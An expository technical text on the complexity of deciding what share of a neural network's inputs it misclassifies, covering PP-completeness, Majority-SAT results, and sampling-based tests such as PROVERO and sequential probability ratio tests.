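Some problems about networks involve finding an object that makes a proportion large enough. For example, to explain a classifier's decision, Wäldchen and colleagues ask whether some set of at most k input features, held at their current values, preserves the decision with probability at least δ when the other features vary at random. Checking a single candidate set means deciding whether the decision changes on at most a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs that share those values.

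The example network gives 111 the wrong label. If x1 is fixed at 1 and the other two features vary, three of the four resulting inputs keep that label, so x1 alone is enough for δ = 0.75. For δ = 0.9, two features are needed, either x1 and x3 or x2 and x3. Fixing x1 and x2 keeps the label with probability only 0.5, which is lower than for x1 alone. Since fixing an extra feature can lower the probability, adding the best feature at each step may not lead to the smallest set that reaches δ.

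Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed δ with 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, this problem is complete for NP with a PP oracle. This class contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a fast algorithm can check using a PP oracle. Here the evidence is the set of features, and the oracle answers the threshold question for it. At δ = 1, the check only has to confirm that no input changes the decision, so it does not need the full power of PP.

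The hardness proof reduces from E-MAJ-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula's first k variables can be set so that more than half of the assignments to the remaining variables satisfy the formula. E-MAJ-SAT is known to be complete for NP with a PP oracle. In the feature problem, we can choose which variables to hold at their current values, but not the values themselves. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore give each of the k variables two copies, one currently 0 and the other currently 1. Holding the first copy represents setting the variable to 0, and holding the second represents setting it to 1.

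When the two copies of any variable differ, a random bit determines whether the circuit flips its output. Those cases split evenly, so only cases in which all copies agree can create a majority. Holding both copies of a variable makes them always differ, so the probability is exactly ½, which is not enough. Holding neither gives the average of the probabilities for holding each copy alone, so one of those choices is at least as good. The 2019 proof instead uses the claim that adding the second copy leaves the probability unchanged. That claim is false even for a formula with a single variable, where the probability rises from ½ to ¾, but the averaging argument repairs the proof.

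One further step changes the threshold from "more than one half" to "at least δ". Another discourages holding any of the remaining variables by replacing each one with three copies and using the parity of their values. Holding one or two copies still leaves the parity random.

Finding a small set of features stays hard even when checking a set against the threshold δ becomes easy. Suppose an algorithm may give either answer when the best set's probability lies between δ − γ and δ. For γ = 0.1, Wäldchen and colleagues can then check a candidate set with 220 random draws, regardless of the number of features d. But unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any fixed α > 0.

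Backdoor detection also involves a search. For triggers that overwrite part of an input with values from a finite list, Wurm proves that deciding whether one works on every input is complete for NP with an NP oracle. If the trigger only has to work on most inputs, the problem on 0/1 inputs is complete for NP with a PP oracle. The trigger is the certificate, and the oracle checks whether it works on more than half of the inputs. Hardness follows from E-MAJ-SAT for CNF formulas. The trigger sets the first k variables of a clause network, and the attacker's chosen label is the one the network outputs when every clause is true.

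## Is the threshold question easier than the count?

Huang and colleagues say it would be better to compute the safe share exactly, but because this is #P-hard, they offer the threshold question as a "computationally easier" alternative. They cite the chain of classes NP ⊆ PP ⊆ #P and conclude that a threshold reduces the complexity, although they still expect exact algorithms to perform poorly in the worst case.

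The second link of the chain compares unlike things, since PP contains yes-or-no questions and #P contains functions. We could try to fix this by treating each question as a function that returns 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Such a function is in #P only if some fast checker accepts exactly one piece of evidence for every "yes" and none for every "no". If every question in PP had such a checker, PP would equal NP, which few theorists believe.

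Oracles let us compare the two problems. Anyone who knows the count m can answer the threshold question with one comparison, so counting is at least as hard. But the threshold question is not easier by this measure, because an oracle for threshold questions is almost as useful as the count itself.

### The count from n + 1 answers

A region of n 0/1 inputs has 2^n members, so there are 2^n + 1 possible counts, from 0 to 2^n. A threshold of (k − ½)/2^n separates networks with at least k failures from networks with fewer. No network has exactly that share of failures, so it doesn't matter whether the inequality is strict. Each answer can rule out about half of the remaining counts, so n + 1 answers are always enough to find the exact count.

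For the eight-input network, the count m is between 0 and 8. We first ask whether m is at least 5 (a threshold of 0.5625). It isn't, so m is between 0 and 4. We then ask whether m is at least 3 (0.3125) and, since it is, whether m is at least 4 (0.4375). It is, so m = 4. This took three questions, and no network with eight inputs in its region needs more than four.

The number of answers the search needs grows with the number of input variables, not with the size of the region. For black-and-white images of 784 pixels, where the region can hold 2^784 images, the search takes at most 785 answers. If a program answered each threshold question in a second, the search would find the exact count in about 13 minutes. No search using only yes-or-no answers can guarantee fewer, because n answers distinguish at most 2^n cases and there are 2^784 + 1 possible counts, including zero.

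The search needs thresholds with up to n + 1 binary digits, but Huang and colleagues' definition allows only thresholds of a fixed length, such as 64-bit floating-point numbers. Just below one half, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are 2^(−54) apart. With 100 input variables, about 70 trillion possible counts fit between two neighbours, and the search cannot distinguish them. However, this restriction does not make the question easier, because we can keep the threshold at one half and change the network instead.

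### A threshold of one half is enough

To test whether a network has at least k failures, we add one 0/1 input, z. When z is 0, the new network behaves like the original, which has m failures. When z is 1, it gives the wrong label only when x1 x2 x3, read as a binary number, is at least k. There are 2^n − k such inputs, so the new network has m + 2^n − k failures among 2^(n+1) inputs. That is at least half exactly when m is at least k.

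The same three questions now all use a threshold of one half.

| k | Failures with z = 0 | Failures with z = 1 | Total out of 16 | At least half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 (101, 110, 111) | 7 | no |
| 3 | 4 | 5 (011 and above) | 9 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | 4 (100 and above) | 8 | yes |

If the question is whether more than half of the inputs fail, the cut-off for z = 1 should be k − 1 instead of k. Each row then has one more failure, for totals of 8, 10 and 9, and the answers stay the same.

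The change costs four ReLUs. Let v = 4x1 + 2x2 + x3 be the binary value of the input, and let f be the original output, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

c = max(0, v − k + 1) − max(0, v − k)

is 1 when v is at least k and 0 when it is not, and the new output is

max(0, f − z) + max(0, c + z − 1).

The output is f when z = 0, because the second term vanishes, and c when z = 1, because the first term vanishes. The all-zero input still gets the correct label, so it can remain the reference.

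Akmal and Williams trace the original form of this argument, for logical formulas, to Gill and Simon. It uses the same padding that made Majority-SAT PP-hard. Together with the clause network, it shows that a polynomial-time algorithm with a PP oracle can compute any function in #P, by translating the function into a count of adversarial examples and then searching for the count. Conversely, one call to a #P oracle answers any question in PP. Polynomial-time algorithms therefore gain the same power from either oracle, written P^PP = P^#P. A polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold question would give one for the count, and vice versa.

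So for networks in general, it is wrong to call the threshold question "computationally easier" than the count if that refers to what polynomial time can achieve in the worst case. Its only advantage is a shorter answer, one bit instead of n + 1.

### What Toda's theorem adds

Counting failures and testing their proportion are both probably much harder than finding one failure, because Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm with a PP oracle can decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. This hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that starts with NP, and each later class is NP with an oracle for the class before it.

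Wurm classified one version of backdoor detection, which asks whether some trigger works on every input, as complete for NP with an NP oracle. By Toda's theorem, a fast program for exact threshold questions would also give a fast way to answer this question, even though it doesn't involve proportions. If the threshold question belonged to any level of the polynomial hierarchy, all the higher levels would collapse into that level, contrary to what most theorists expect.

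Deciding whether more than half of the inputs fail is therefore probably much harder than deciding whether any input fails. This is the first link in Huang and colleagues' chain, NP ⊆ PP. Finding the exact number of failures then requires answering the threshold question only n + 1 times.

### Where a fixed threshold does help

The padding argument changes the network for every k, so it applies only if the threshold program also accepts the changed networks. If the program handles only a narrower class that excludes them, testing a fixed threshold can be much easier than counting. Formulas with short clauses are the best-known example. Counting their satisfying assignments is #P-complete even with two literals per clause, but for any fixed rational threshold between 0 and 1, Akmal and Williams's algorithm decides in linear time whether the share of assignments that satisfy the formula reaches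 it.

A formula with the same literal in every clause shows how this can happen:

(x OR a1 OR b1) AND (x OR a2 OR b2) AND (x OR a3 OR b3) AND ...

If every clause of a formula with n variables contains x and two other literals, setting x to 1 satisfies every clause, so at least half of all assignments satisfy the formula. The exact count is 2^(n−1) plus the number of solutions of the two-literal formula that remains when x is 0. That number can be as hard to compute as any function in #P, but we can answer the majority question by checking that x appears in every clause.

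For other formulas, Akmal and Williams look for *sunflowers*, which are groups of clauses that all contain the same literals, called the core, and otherwise share no variables. If the core is x and the sunflower has eight three-literal clauses, setting x to 0 leaves eight independent two-literal clauses. A random assignment satisfies all of them with probability (3/4)^8, or about 10 percent, so a large sunflower behaves almost like the single clause x. If the formula also has a three-literal clause without x, that clause is true with probability at most 7/8 when x is 1. The share of assignments that satisfy the whole formula is then at most the average of 10 percent and 87.5 percent, or just under 49 percent.

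The algorithm for "at least half" with three-literal clauses goes as follows:

1. If one literal occurs in every clause, answer "yes".
2. Otherwise, greedily collect three-literal clauses that share no variables. Six of them limit the share to (7/8)^6, or 45 percent, so the answer is "no".
3. Suppose there are only five. Every other three-literal clause contains at least one of their 15 variables, so each way of fixing those variables leaves clauses of at most two literals. Look among these for two-literal clauses that share no variables.
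4. If some setting leaves 242 of them, answer "no". If three were already in the original formula, they limit the share to (3/4)^3, or 42 percent. Otherwise at least 240 of them lost a literal when the variables were fixed. The 15 variables have only 30 literals, so at least eight clauses lost the same one and form a sunflower. By step 1, some clause lacks that literal, and the 49 percent limit applies.
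5. If every setting leaves fewer, fix the variables of those clauses too. Only single-literal clauses remain, and their solutions are easy to count.

Every three-literal formula therefore has a majority obvious from its clauses, a satisfying share below one half by a fixed margin, or a structure simple enough for exact counting. For two-literal clauses, the algorithm returns the exact count whenever the share is at least a chosen value α, and its running time grows at most polynomially in 1/α. Two-literal formulas that are hard to count must therefore have a satisfying share that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n.

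Asking whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula means asking for the leading binary digit of the count (leaving aside formulas that every assignment satisfies). With short clauses, the first few digits are easy to compute, but later ones are not. Akmal and Williams cite a proof by Bailey, Dalmau and Kolaitis that it is PP-complete to decide whether a three-literal formula has at least 2^(n/3) satisfying assignments. For 300 variables, that threshold is a 2^(−200) share of all assignments. The last digit, which determines whether the count is odd or even, is also hard to compute. By Toda's theorem, a fast randomised algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Exact counting requires all of these digits, so a fast test for one half does not lead to a fast way of counting.

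### Gaps below the threshold

Tantau (2022), in *On the Satisfaction Probability of k-CNF Formulas*, explains why a fixed threshold is so much easier for short clauses. For any limit on clause length and any threshold above zero, there is an interval just below the threshold that contains no formula's satisfying share. With two-literal clauses, the possible shares from the top are 1, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16, 17/32 and so on, getting ever closer to 1/2. After 1/2 itself, the next possible share is 15/32, so a two-literal formula that falls short of one half has a share of at most 46.9 percent. Without a limit on clause length, there are no gaps, because every fraction m/2^e between 0 and 1 is the share of some formula.

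Tantau uses the gap in a much simpler algorithm, which replaces large sunflowers with their cores. Suppose a two-literal formula contains x OR a, x OR b, x OR c, x OR d and x OR e. We add x as a clause of its own, which makes every clause containing x redundant. This rules out only assignments with x = 0 and a = b = c = d = e = 1, which are at most 1/64 of the total. If the share of satisfying assignments was at least 32/64, it is now at least 31/64, and since no such formula has a share strictly between 30/64 and 32/64, it must still be at least one half. If the share was below one half, it stays there, because adding a clause cannot increase it. Repeating the step leaves a formula whose size has a fixed limit, however long the original was, and a program can check all its assignments.

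Tantau also proves that a formula with short clauses reaches the threshold exactly when every group of at most C of its clauses does, where C depends only on the clause length and the threshold. Every "no" answer therefore has a short proof, consisting of at most C clauses that together exclude too many assignments. For networks in general, some "no" answers have no short proof unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

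These gaps lie below the threshold, not above it, so "at least" and "more than" questions can differ in difficulty. The strict majority question is NP-complete for formulas with four or more literals per clause. This is because, when the same literal appears in every clause of a four-literal formula, answering the question requires solving 3SAT on the remaining literals. With three literals per clause, only a 2SAT problem remains, which is easy to solve.

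Tantau extended this to every clause length and every threshold θ. Deciding whether the share is more than θ is always either NP-complete, NL-complete or in AC0. NL contains the questions that a guessing algorithm can answer with very little memory, such as whether a directed graph has a path between two points. AC0 contains the questions that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can answer. Both NL and AC0 lie inside P.

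Which group applies depends on the formulas whose share is exactly θ. If one of them has a clause with room for three more literals, we can add the clauses of a 3SAT problem to that clause, and any solution to the 3SAT problem then lifts the share above θ. If no clause has room for more than two, the added problem is 2SAT, which is NL-complete. The longer clauses must not already imply the short one, or the added literals would make no difference. With at most four literals per clause, the classification gives the following.

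| Threshold θ | A formula with exactly that share | Most room in a clause | Is the share more than θ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15/16 | a OR b OR c OR d | none | in AC0 |
| 3/4 | a OR b | two literals | NL-complete |
| 1/2 | x | three literals | NP-complete |
| 63/128 | (a OR b) AND (c OR d) AND (e OR f OR g) | two literals | NL-complete |
| 15/32 | x AND (a OR b OR c OR d) | three literals | NP-complete |

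The question is hard at a threshold of 50 percent, easy at 49.2 percent and hard again at 46.9 percent. It is easy for every clause length at a threshold of 1/3 or 1/100, because no formula's share of satisfying assignments can equal either fraction. None of these questions is PP-complete unless PP collapses to NP.

Limiting clause length also makes E-MAJ-SAT easier. Wäldchen and colleagues' result on explaining decisions and Wurm's result on backdoors that work on most inputs both rely on this problem. Akmal and Williams show that it is NP-complete for any fixed limit of three or more literals per clause, and in P for a limit of two.

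### Why networks do not inherit the ease

Padding fails when clauses are short, because each short clause excludes a large block of assignments. To test for at least k solutions, we need a second formula with exactly 2^n − k satisfying assignments. For n = 3 and k = 5, x1 AND (x2 OR x3) has the required three. For k = 1, the formula must exclude a single assignment, which takes a clause containing every variable, such as x1 OR x2 OR x3. A three-literal clause always excludes at least an eighth of all assignments, so with 100 variables, no formula made of three-literal clauses can exclude just one assignment, or even just a billion.

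Splitting long clauses into short ones does not solve this. The usual method gives each intermediate OR its own variable, as the gate-by-gate formula does. The number of solutions stays the same, but each new variable halves the share of assignments that are solutions. Splitting a clause of 100 literals into clauses of three takes 97 new variables. This reduces a share of one half to 2^(−98), so an algorithm for a fixed share no longer applies.

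Neither obstacle exists for networks. Each neuron in a fully connected first layer reads every input, so two such neurons can compare the input's binary value with any k, as in the padded network above. The threshold question remains PP-complete even if each neuron reads at most two values, provided that the number of layers can grow. One neuron can compute whether a and b are both false, and the next layer can combine its result with others, so seven layers of OR operations cover a clause of 100 literals. Hidden neurons hold these intermediate values, so the region does not grow and the failing share does not change.

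To prove that a single long clause restores PP-completeness, Akmal and Williams start from a formula F whose clauses have at most three literals. They want to know whether F's share is at least 2^(−t), where t may grow with the number of variables. They add a new variable z to every clause of F, and then add one long clause,

NOT z OR y1 OR y2 OR ... OR yt,

with t further new variables. When z is 0, the long clause is true and the share is that of F. When z is 1, the clauses of F are all true and the long clause holds with probability 1 − 2^(−t). The average of the two is at least one half exactly when F's share is at least 2^(−t). One long clause thus turns an exponentially small threshold, which is PP-complete even for three-literal clauses, into a threshold of one half.

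The efficient algorithms carry over to a clause network if all its clauses are short, since we can read the formula off the weights. We have no reason to expect trained networks to take that form. Their threshold questions can still be easier when the failing share is far from the threshold, because we can then use random sampling to estimate which side it is on.

### The majority theorem for three neurons per layer

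The difference between short and long clauses matters for a recent proof by Bournez and colleagues. In Theorem 4.16 of their October 2026 paper, they state that it is PP-complete to decide whether a network with one input and three neurons per layer outputs 0 on more than half of the 2^n encoded inputs. They start from a formula with three-literal clauses, build a network whose zeros match the formula's satisfying assignments, and conclude that the question is as hard as Majority-3SAT, "which is PP-complete".

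Majority-3SAT is in P, both in the strict version that the theorem uses and in the "at least half" version. The reduction is correct, but because it starts from an easy problem, it doesn't show that the network question is hard. Tantau notes that Akmal and Williams list at least 15 papers from the preceding two decades that also claimed or conjectured that Majority-3SAT is hard, and Williams admits to having been confused about it himself. Huang and colleagues' PP-completeness proof avoids this problem because it starts from formulas with clauses of any length.

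The theorem is still true, and its proof can be repaired by starting from formulas with clauses of any length, for which the strict majority question is PP-complete. The network can handle these formulas without any change to its design. For each clause it reads all n digits of the input in turn, whether or not the variable occurs in the clause, so the flag that tracks the clause can fall by 3/4 at the first true literal, wherever that is. Take the clause x1 OR x2 OR x3 OR x4 and the assignment 0001, with digits 3, 3, 3, 1. If this is the formula's first clause, the flag stays at 3/4 for three digits and drops to 0 at the fourth. A clause of 100 literals needs as many layers as a clause of three, the width is still 3, and the argument that the final output is 0 only when every clause is true doesn't depend on clause length. The only preparation needed is to drop any clause that contains both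 a variable and its negation.

One could also keep the three-literal clauses and make the threshold part of the input, which would then consist of a network and a number k. Akmal and Williams point out that deciding whether a three-literal formula has at least 2^k satisfying assignments is PP-complete when k is part of the input, and the width-3 construction preserves the number of solutions. This would prove a slightly different theorem, because the threshold would no longer be fixed at one half.

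The counting theorem in the same paper is unaffected, because counting the solutions of three-literal formulas is #P-complete. The faulty step in the majority proof is in the first version of the paper, dated 5 October 2026.

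## When does random sampling settle the threshold question?

The threshold question is PP-complete because the share of inputs on which a network fails can be extremely close to the threshold. When the gap is larger, running the network on random inputs shows which side of the threshold the share is on. The number of runs depends on the gap and the probability of error we accept, not on the number of inputs, so a region of 10^236 images needs no more runs than a region of a thousand.

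### Each draw is a coin toss

Suppose we draw N inputs from the region independently and uniformly at random. Each draw fails with probability p. Let p̂ be the share of draws that fail. We want to know how likely p̂ is to differ from p by η or more.

Write X_i = 1 if draw i fails and 0 otherwise. For any s > 0, p̂ exceeds p by at least η exactly when

e^(s × Σ(X_i − p)) ≥ e^(sNη).

A non-negative random quantity with mean M reaches a value v with probability at most M/v (Markov's inequality). Because the draws are independent, the mean of the left side is a product of N means, one per draw. Each is at most e^(s²/8), by a lemma of Hoeffding's that covers any quantity confined to an interval of length 1. Therefore

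P(p̂ − p ≥ η) ≤ e^(Ns²/8 − sNη).

The right side is smallest at s = 4η, where it equals e^(−2Nη²). The same argument covers misses in the other direction, so the probability of missing by η either way is at most 2e^(−2Nη²). This is at most δ when

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2η²).

For δ = 0.001, the bound gives these numbers.

| Gap η | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 380 |
| 0.01 | about 38,000 |
| 0.001 | about 3.8 million |
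| 2^(−20) | about 4.2 trillion |

We answer the threshold question by comparing p̂ with θ. If p is at least η away from θ, the answer can be wrong only if p̂ misses p by at least η. For any one network, only misses in one direction matter, so ln(1/δ)/(2η²) draws are enough, about 9 percent fewer than in the table. Cutting δ from one in a thousand to one in a million at most doubles the number of draws, while halving η quadruples it.

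The method also needs a way to draw points uniformly from the region. If each pixel may change by up to r independently of the others, we can draw each change separately. If the limit is on the Euclidean distance from the reference input, the region is a ball. Drawing from a surrounding cube until a point lands inside the ball is impractical in high dimensions, since even in 20 dimensions the ball fills only about one forty-millionth of the cube. Huang and colleagues instead draw a random direction from a normal distribution and then rescale its length, which takes time proportional to the number of dimensions.

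### When the gap closes

For twenty 0/1 inputs, the last row of the table requires more runs than checking every combination, which takes only about a million. In the eight-input network, where p is one half, a threshold of one half leaves no gap. After any odd number of draws, p̂ is above θ with probability exactly one half, so more draws don't help. If we know the size of the region, we know that the next possible share is 5/8, so we can compare p̂ with 9/16 instead. That leaves a gap of 1/16 on either side, and 885 draws then bring the error below 0.001. With n 0/1 inputs, however, this method leaves a gap of only 2^(−(n+1)), so the number of draws grows like 4^n.

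The exact result needs a *promise*, a condition that every input must meet. Here the promise is that p and θ differ by at least η, where η shrinks no faster than an inverse polynomial such as 1/n or 1/n². Sampling then answers the threshold question in randomised polynomial time, with any fixed error probability. Without the promise, the question is PP-complete. If a network breaks the promise, the algorithm still gives an answer, but it may be no better than a random guess. In general we can't check the promise beforehand, since deciding whether p is at least θ + η is itself a threshold question.

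Every problem in BPP can be expressed as a threshold question with a promised gap. Given a fast randomised algorithm that is right with probability at least 2/3, we can build a network whose inputs are the algorithm's coin tosses and whose label is wrong when the algorithm answers "yes". The failing share of inputs is then at least 2/3 if the correct answer is "yes" and at most 1/3 if it is "no", so it is always at least 1/6 away from a threshold of 1/2. BPP differs from PP in the same way that a threshold question with a promised gap differs from one without.

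Testing p against a threshold is about as hard as estimating it, just as exact threshold questions are about as hard as exact counting. The draws that settle the threshold question also give p to within η, whatever p is. Conversely, six tests with a gap of 0.01, each halving the range of possible values of p, locate p to within 0.02.

Huang and colleagues write that even a random estimate of the safe share takes exponential time in the worst case. That can hold for a fixed relative error, because the share may be as small as 2^(−n), but it is false for a fixed additive error. They also object that someone who compares an estimate with a safety limit does not know the probability of a wrong decision. Hoeffding's inequality puts an upper bound on that probability for any assumed gap between the true share and the limit.

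### A test with two thresholds

Huang and colleagues propose a test that chooses between two hypotheses, p < θ (the network passes) and p ≥ θ (it fails). The probability of passing a network that should fail is at most β, and the probability of failing one that should pass is at most α. They set both α and β to 0.001.

No sample size can guarantee both error limits when p may be arbitrarily close to θ. Huang and colleagues first consider limiting α only for shares up to the next machine number below θ. With 64-bit numbers and a threshold of 1 percent, that would take about 10^35 draws. In practice they use a second threshold, θ' = θ − min(θ(1 − θ), 0.005), which they call ε'. For θ = 1 percent, θ' is 0.5 percent. A network whose share lies between the two thresholds ought to pass but may fail, while the limit on wrong passes holds however close the share is to θ. They accept this because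 passing an unsafe network is the more dangerous mistake. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) similarly calculates the number of test cases for AI systems by assuming that the true failure rate is about half the limit.

The sample size follows from the spread of p̂. By the central limit theorem, p̂ is approximately normal around p, with standard deviation s(p)/√N, where s(p) is the standard deviation of a single draw. For error rates of 0.001, the cut-off has to lie 3.09 standard deviations below θ and 3.09 above θ', which gives

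√N = 3.09 × (s(θ) + s(θ')) / (θ − θ').

The standard deviation of a single draw is √(p(1 − p)), but the 2021 version of the paper uses the variance, p(1 − p), in its place. At 1 percent, this makes the standard deviation 0.0099 instead of 0.0995, and the formula gives 85 draws instead of 11,044. A separate rule, N ≥ 9(1 − θ)/θ, keeps the sample large enough for the normal approximation and raises the number from 85 to 891.

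With 891 draws, the printed cut-off allows up to seven failures. A network that fails on exactly 1 percent of its inputs averages 8.91 failures, and the binomial distribution gives it a probability of 0.333 of having seven or fewer. The test therefore passes such a network one time in three, although β promises one time in a thousand. The error occurs at every threshold:

| Threshold θ | Draws, as printed | Probability of passing when p = θ | Reported time for ResNet18 | Draws with the standard deviation |
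|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,991 | 0.46 | 3.34 s | about 10,200 |
| 1% | 891 | 0.33 | 0.30 s | about 11,000 |
| 10% | 11,829 | 0.18 | 4.05 s | about 134,000 |
| 20% | 38,379 | 0.11 | 12.89 s | about 242,000 |

The experiments appear to have used the printed formula. Dividing the reported times for ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, by the printed sample sizes gives about a third of a millisecond per draw at every threshold. The 1 percent test took a tenth as long as the 0.1 percent test, whereas with the correct sample sizes it would have taken slightly longer.

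The mistake matters mainly for networks near the threshold. At 1 percent, the printed test passes a network with twice the permitted share of failures only about three times in a thousand. Huang and colleagues report that failures increase sharply once the perturbations exceed a certain size, so their curves of how many regions pass at each size are probably close to correct. But the stated error rate would badly mislead anyone who relied on it for a single borderline network.

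Taking the square root fixes the formula. The test then draws 11,044 inputs and allows up to 78 failures. It passes a network with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent with probability about 0.0007, and fails a network with a rate of 0.5 percent with probability about 0.0015. The second probability is slightly over the limit because the formula uses a normal approximation, which gets less accurate as failures get rarer.

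An exact binomial calculation avoids the problem. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) uses one to test whether a failure probability exceeds 1 percent. The starting assumption is that it does, and a network passes only if so few failures would be improbable under that assumption. With 891 draws and an error rate of 0.001, a network would pass only if no draw failed. A network with a true share of 0.5 percent, which is below the threshold, would then pass only about one time in 87, so a useful test at this threshold needs many more draws.

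### Running times against a verifier

Huang and colleagues timed their test against ERAN, a verifier used to prove that no input in the region fails. They used thresholds of 0.1 and 0.01 percent, where the test's question is most like ERAN's. On ResNet18, the test took 3.34 seconds at the higher threshold and 40.07 at the lower, while ERAN took 2,971. On a seven-layer fully connected network, the times were 0.51, 5.87 and 530 seconds. The test's speed advantage was smallest on a convolutional network for handwritten digits, where it took 0.55 and 2.68 seconds and ERAN took 3.03.

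The variance error hardly changes these times, because the large-sample rule had already raised the sample size at such low thresholds. The correct formula requires about 13 percent more draws at the 0.1 percent threshold and 8 percent more at 0.01 percent. The error affects the verdicts more, because the printed test allows eight failures at both thresholds and the corrected test allows none. The printed test therefore passes a network exactly at the limit almost half the time.

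The two tools also establish different things, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. When ERAN succeeds, it proves that the region contains no failures. A pass at 0.01 percent could still leave about 10^232 failures among 10^236 images.

### PROVERO

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) describes PROVERO, a tool that varies the number of draws with the network. PROVERO is meant to pass the network if p ≤ θ and fail it if p > θ + η, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. Between θ and θ + η, it may return either verdict. This band has width η, so a cut-off in the middle is η/2 from each edge.

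This band lies above the threshold θ, whereas the one in Huang and colleagues' test lies below it. There is therefore no limit on how often a network can pass when its share of adversarial examples exceeds θ by less than η. In one of the main experiments, θ is 0.01 percent and η is 0.1 percent, so a pass gives evidence only against shares above 0.11 percent, eleven times θ.

PROVERO starts with cheap tests that only a network far from the threshold can settle. Each test compares two values, θ1 and θ2, and takes

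N = (√(3θ1) + √(2θ2))² / (θ2 − θ1)² × ln(1/δ')

draws, where δ' is that test's portion of the permitted error. Tests below θ can only pass the network, and tests above θ + η can only fail it. If neither gives a verdict, PROVERO halves the intervals and tries again, until only the band itself is left.

With θ = 10 percent, η = 1 percent and δ = 1 percent, the first test compares 0 with 10 percent and passes a network if none of 144 draws fails. A later test compares 11 with 55.5 percent and takes 96 draws. The last test compares 10 with 11 percent and takes about 74,000 draws.

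PROVERO's formula comes from Chernoff bounds, which use the fact that rare events vary less. A single draw has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half but only 0.0099 when p is 1 percent. Hoeffding's bound allows for a variance of 0.25 whatever p is. Telling 0.5 percent from 1 percent with a 0.001 chance of error either way takes about 553,000 draws by Hoeffding's bound, 19,243 by PROVERO's formula and 11,044 by the corrected normal formula.

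Baluta and colleagues tested 38 networks with up to about 50 million hidden units, on nearly 37,000 combinations of image and perturbation size. PROVERO gave a definite verdict in more than 95 percent of cases, within 10 minutes each for digit classifiers and about 33 minutes for five large networks trained on ImageNet photographs. ERAN timed out on all five large networks, and on the digit classifiers it was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs once pixels could change by more than 0.05. PROVERO also handles networks that add random noise internally, which ERAN does not. For one such network, the defence PixelDP certified that no input within a certain distance would fail, and PROVERO found that the share of failing inputs was below its thresholds at five times that distance.

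Baluta and colleagues compare PROVERO with a plain estimate that takes 12 ln(1/δ)/η² draws, or 55 million for η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. PROVERO needed 27 times fewer draws at θ = η = 0.01, and 687 times fewer at θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001. But Hoeffding's bound gives the same accuracy as the plain estimate with 10.6 million draws instead of 55 million, which reduces PROVERO's savings to about 5 and 130 times.

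These savings come from the low threshold, which reduces the number of draws the Chernoff bound requires, not from stopping early. At θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, the median run took 83,121 draws, the number the schedule requires when PROVERO runs all eleven tests. When the threshold is smaller than η, no early test can pass a network, so a good network can pass only at the last one. A single test on the final band, with the whole error allowance, would take about 19,000 draws. For the ImageNet networks, Baluta and colleagues report 74 times fewer draws at θ = η = 0.001, but their averages, around 650,000 and more, exceed the maximum of roughly 177,000 that the printed schedule allows at δ = 0.01.

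The proof also has a gap. Baluta and colleagues state the bound on overestimates, P(p̂ ≥ p + η) ≤ e^(−Nη²/(3p)), for every η between 0 and 1, but it is reliable only when η is at most p. For a single draw with p = 0.01 and η = 0.5, the bound gives 0.0002, but the true probability is 0.01. PROVERO uses the bound outside this range in the early tests that can fail a network. At θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first of these tests takes 17 draws and fails the network if any of them fails. A network with a share of exactly 0.1 percent should pass at least 99 percent of the time, but it fails this first test about 1.7 percent of the time. The error is on the cautious side, because wrong passes depend on a different bound that holds throughout.

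### Deciding after every draw

A test can also check its evidence after each draw and stop as soon as there is enough. The classical version is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which *AgentAssay* (2026) applies to AI agents because each trial of an agent is costly. The test keeps a running total of how much better one hypothesis explains the results than the other.

For shares of 1 and 0.5 percent, each failure adds ln(0.01/0.005) = 0.693 to the total, and each correct label subtracts 0.005. With error rates of 0.001, the test rejects the network when the total reaches 6.91 and passes it at −6.91. A network with no failures passes after 1,371 draws, and each failure delays a pass by about 138 draws. On average, the test takes about 3,500 draws if the true share is 1 percent, 4,500 if it is 0.5 percent, and 230 if it is 5 percent. The fixed sample takes 11,044.

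The Wald–Wolfowitz theorem shows that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer draws on average at either of the two hypothesised shares. Between those shares, the sequential test can need more draws than the fixed sample. At a share of about 0.72 percent, failures and correct labels cancel out on average, so the total takes around 13,700 draws to reach a boundary, and the verdict is close to arbitrary.

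*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) permits a third verdict, "inconclusive", for such cases. The test passes a network only if the evidence supports p ≤ θ and fails it only if the evidence supports p > θ + η. When θ < p ≤ θ + η, either of these verdicts counts as an error. The probability of such an error is at most δ, so the test should abstain in that range.

After each draw, ProCerDCL computes a lower and an upper confidence bound for p. It passes the network if the upper bound is at most θ, and fails it if the lower bound is above θ + η. Ordinary confidence bounds would not be valid here, because each has a small chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong grows over thousands of checks. One remedy is to divide δ among all the planned checks. The other is to use a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with probability at least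 1 − δ. If the network has neither passed nor failed after a fixed maximum number of draws, the verdict is "inconclusive". For θ = 1 percent, η = 0.5 percent and δ = 1 percent, the maximum is 22,105 draws.

Li and colleagues checked the error rates on simulated data with 12 known failure shares, using 1,000 runs for each. None of the 10,000 runs outside the band gave a wrong verdict, and only one of the 2,000 runs inside it gave a definite verdict. Every run was decisive when the share was at most half of θ or at least twice θ + η. Close to the threshold, between 88 and 100 percent of runs were inconclusive. This is roughly what we should expect from the sampling bounds, because a test with a limited number of draws can decide cases far from the threshold but will often be inconclusive near it.

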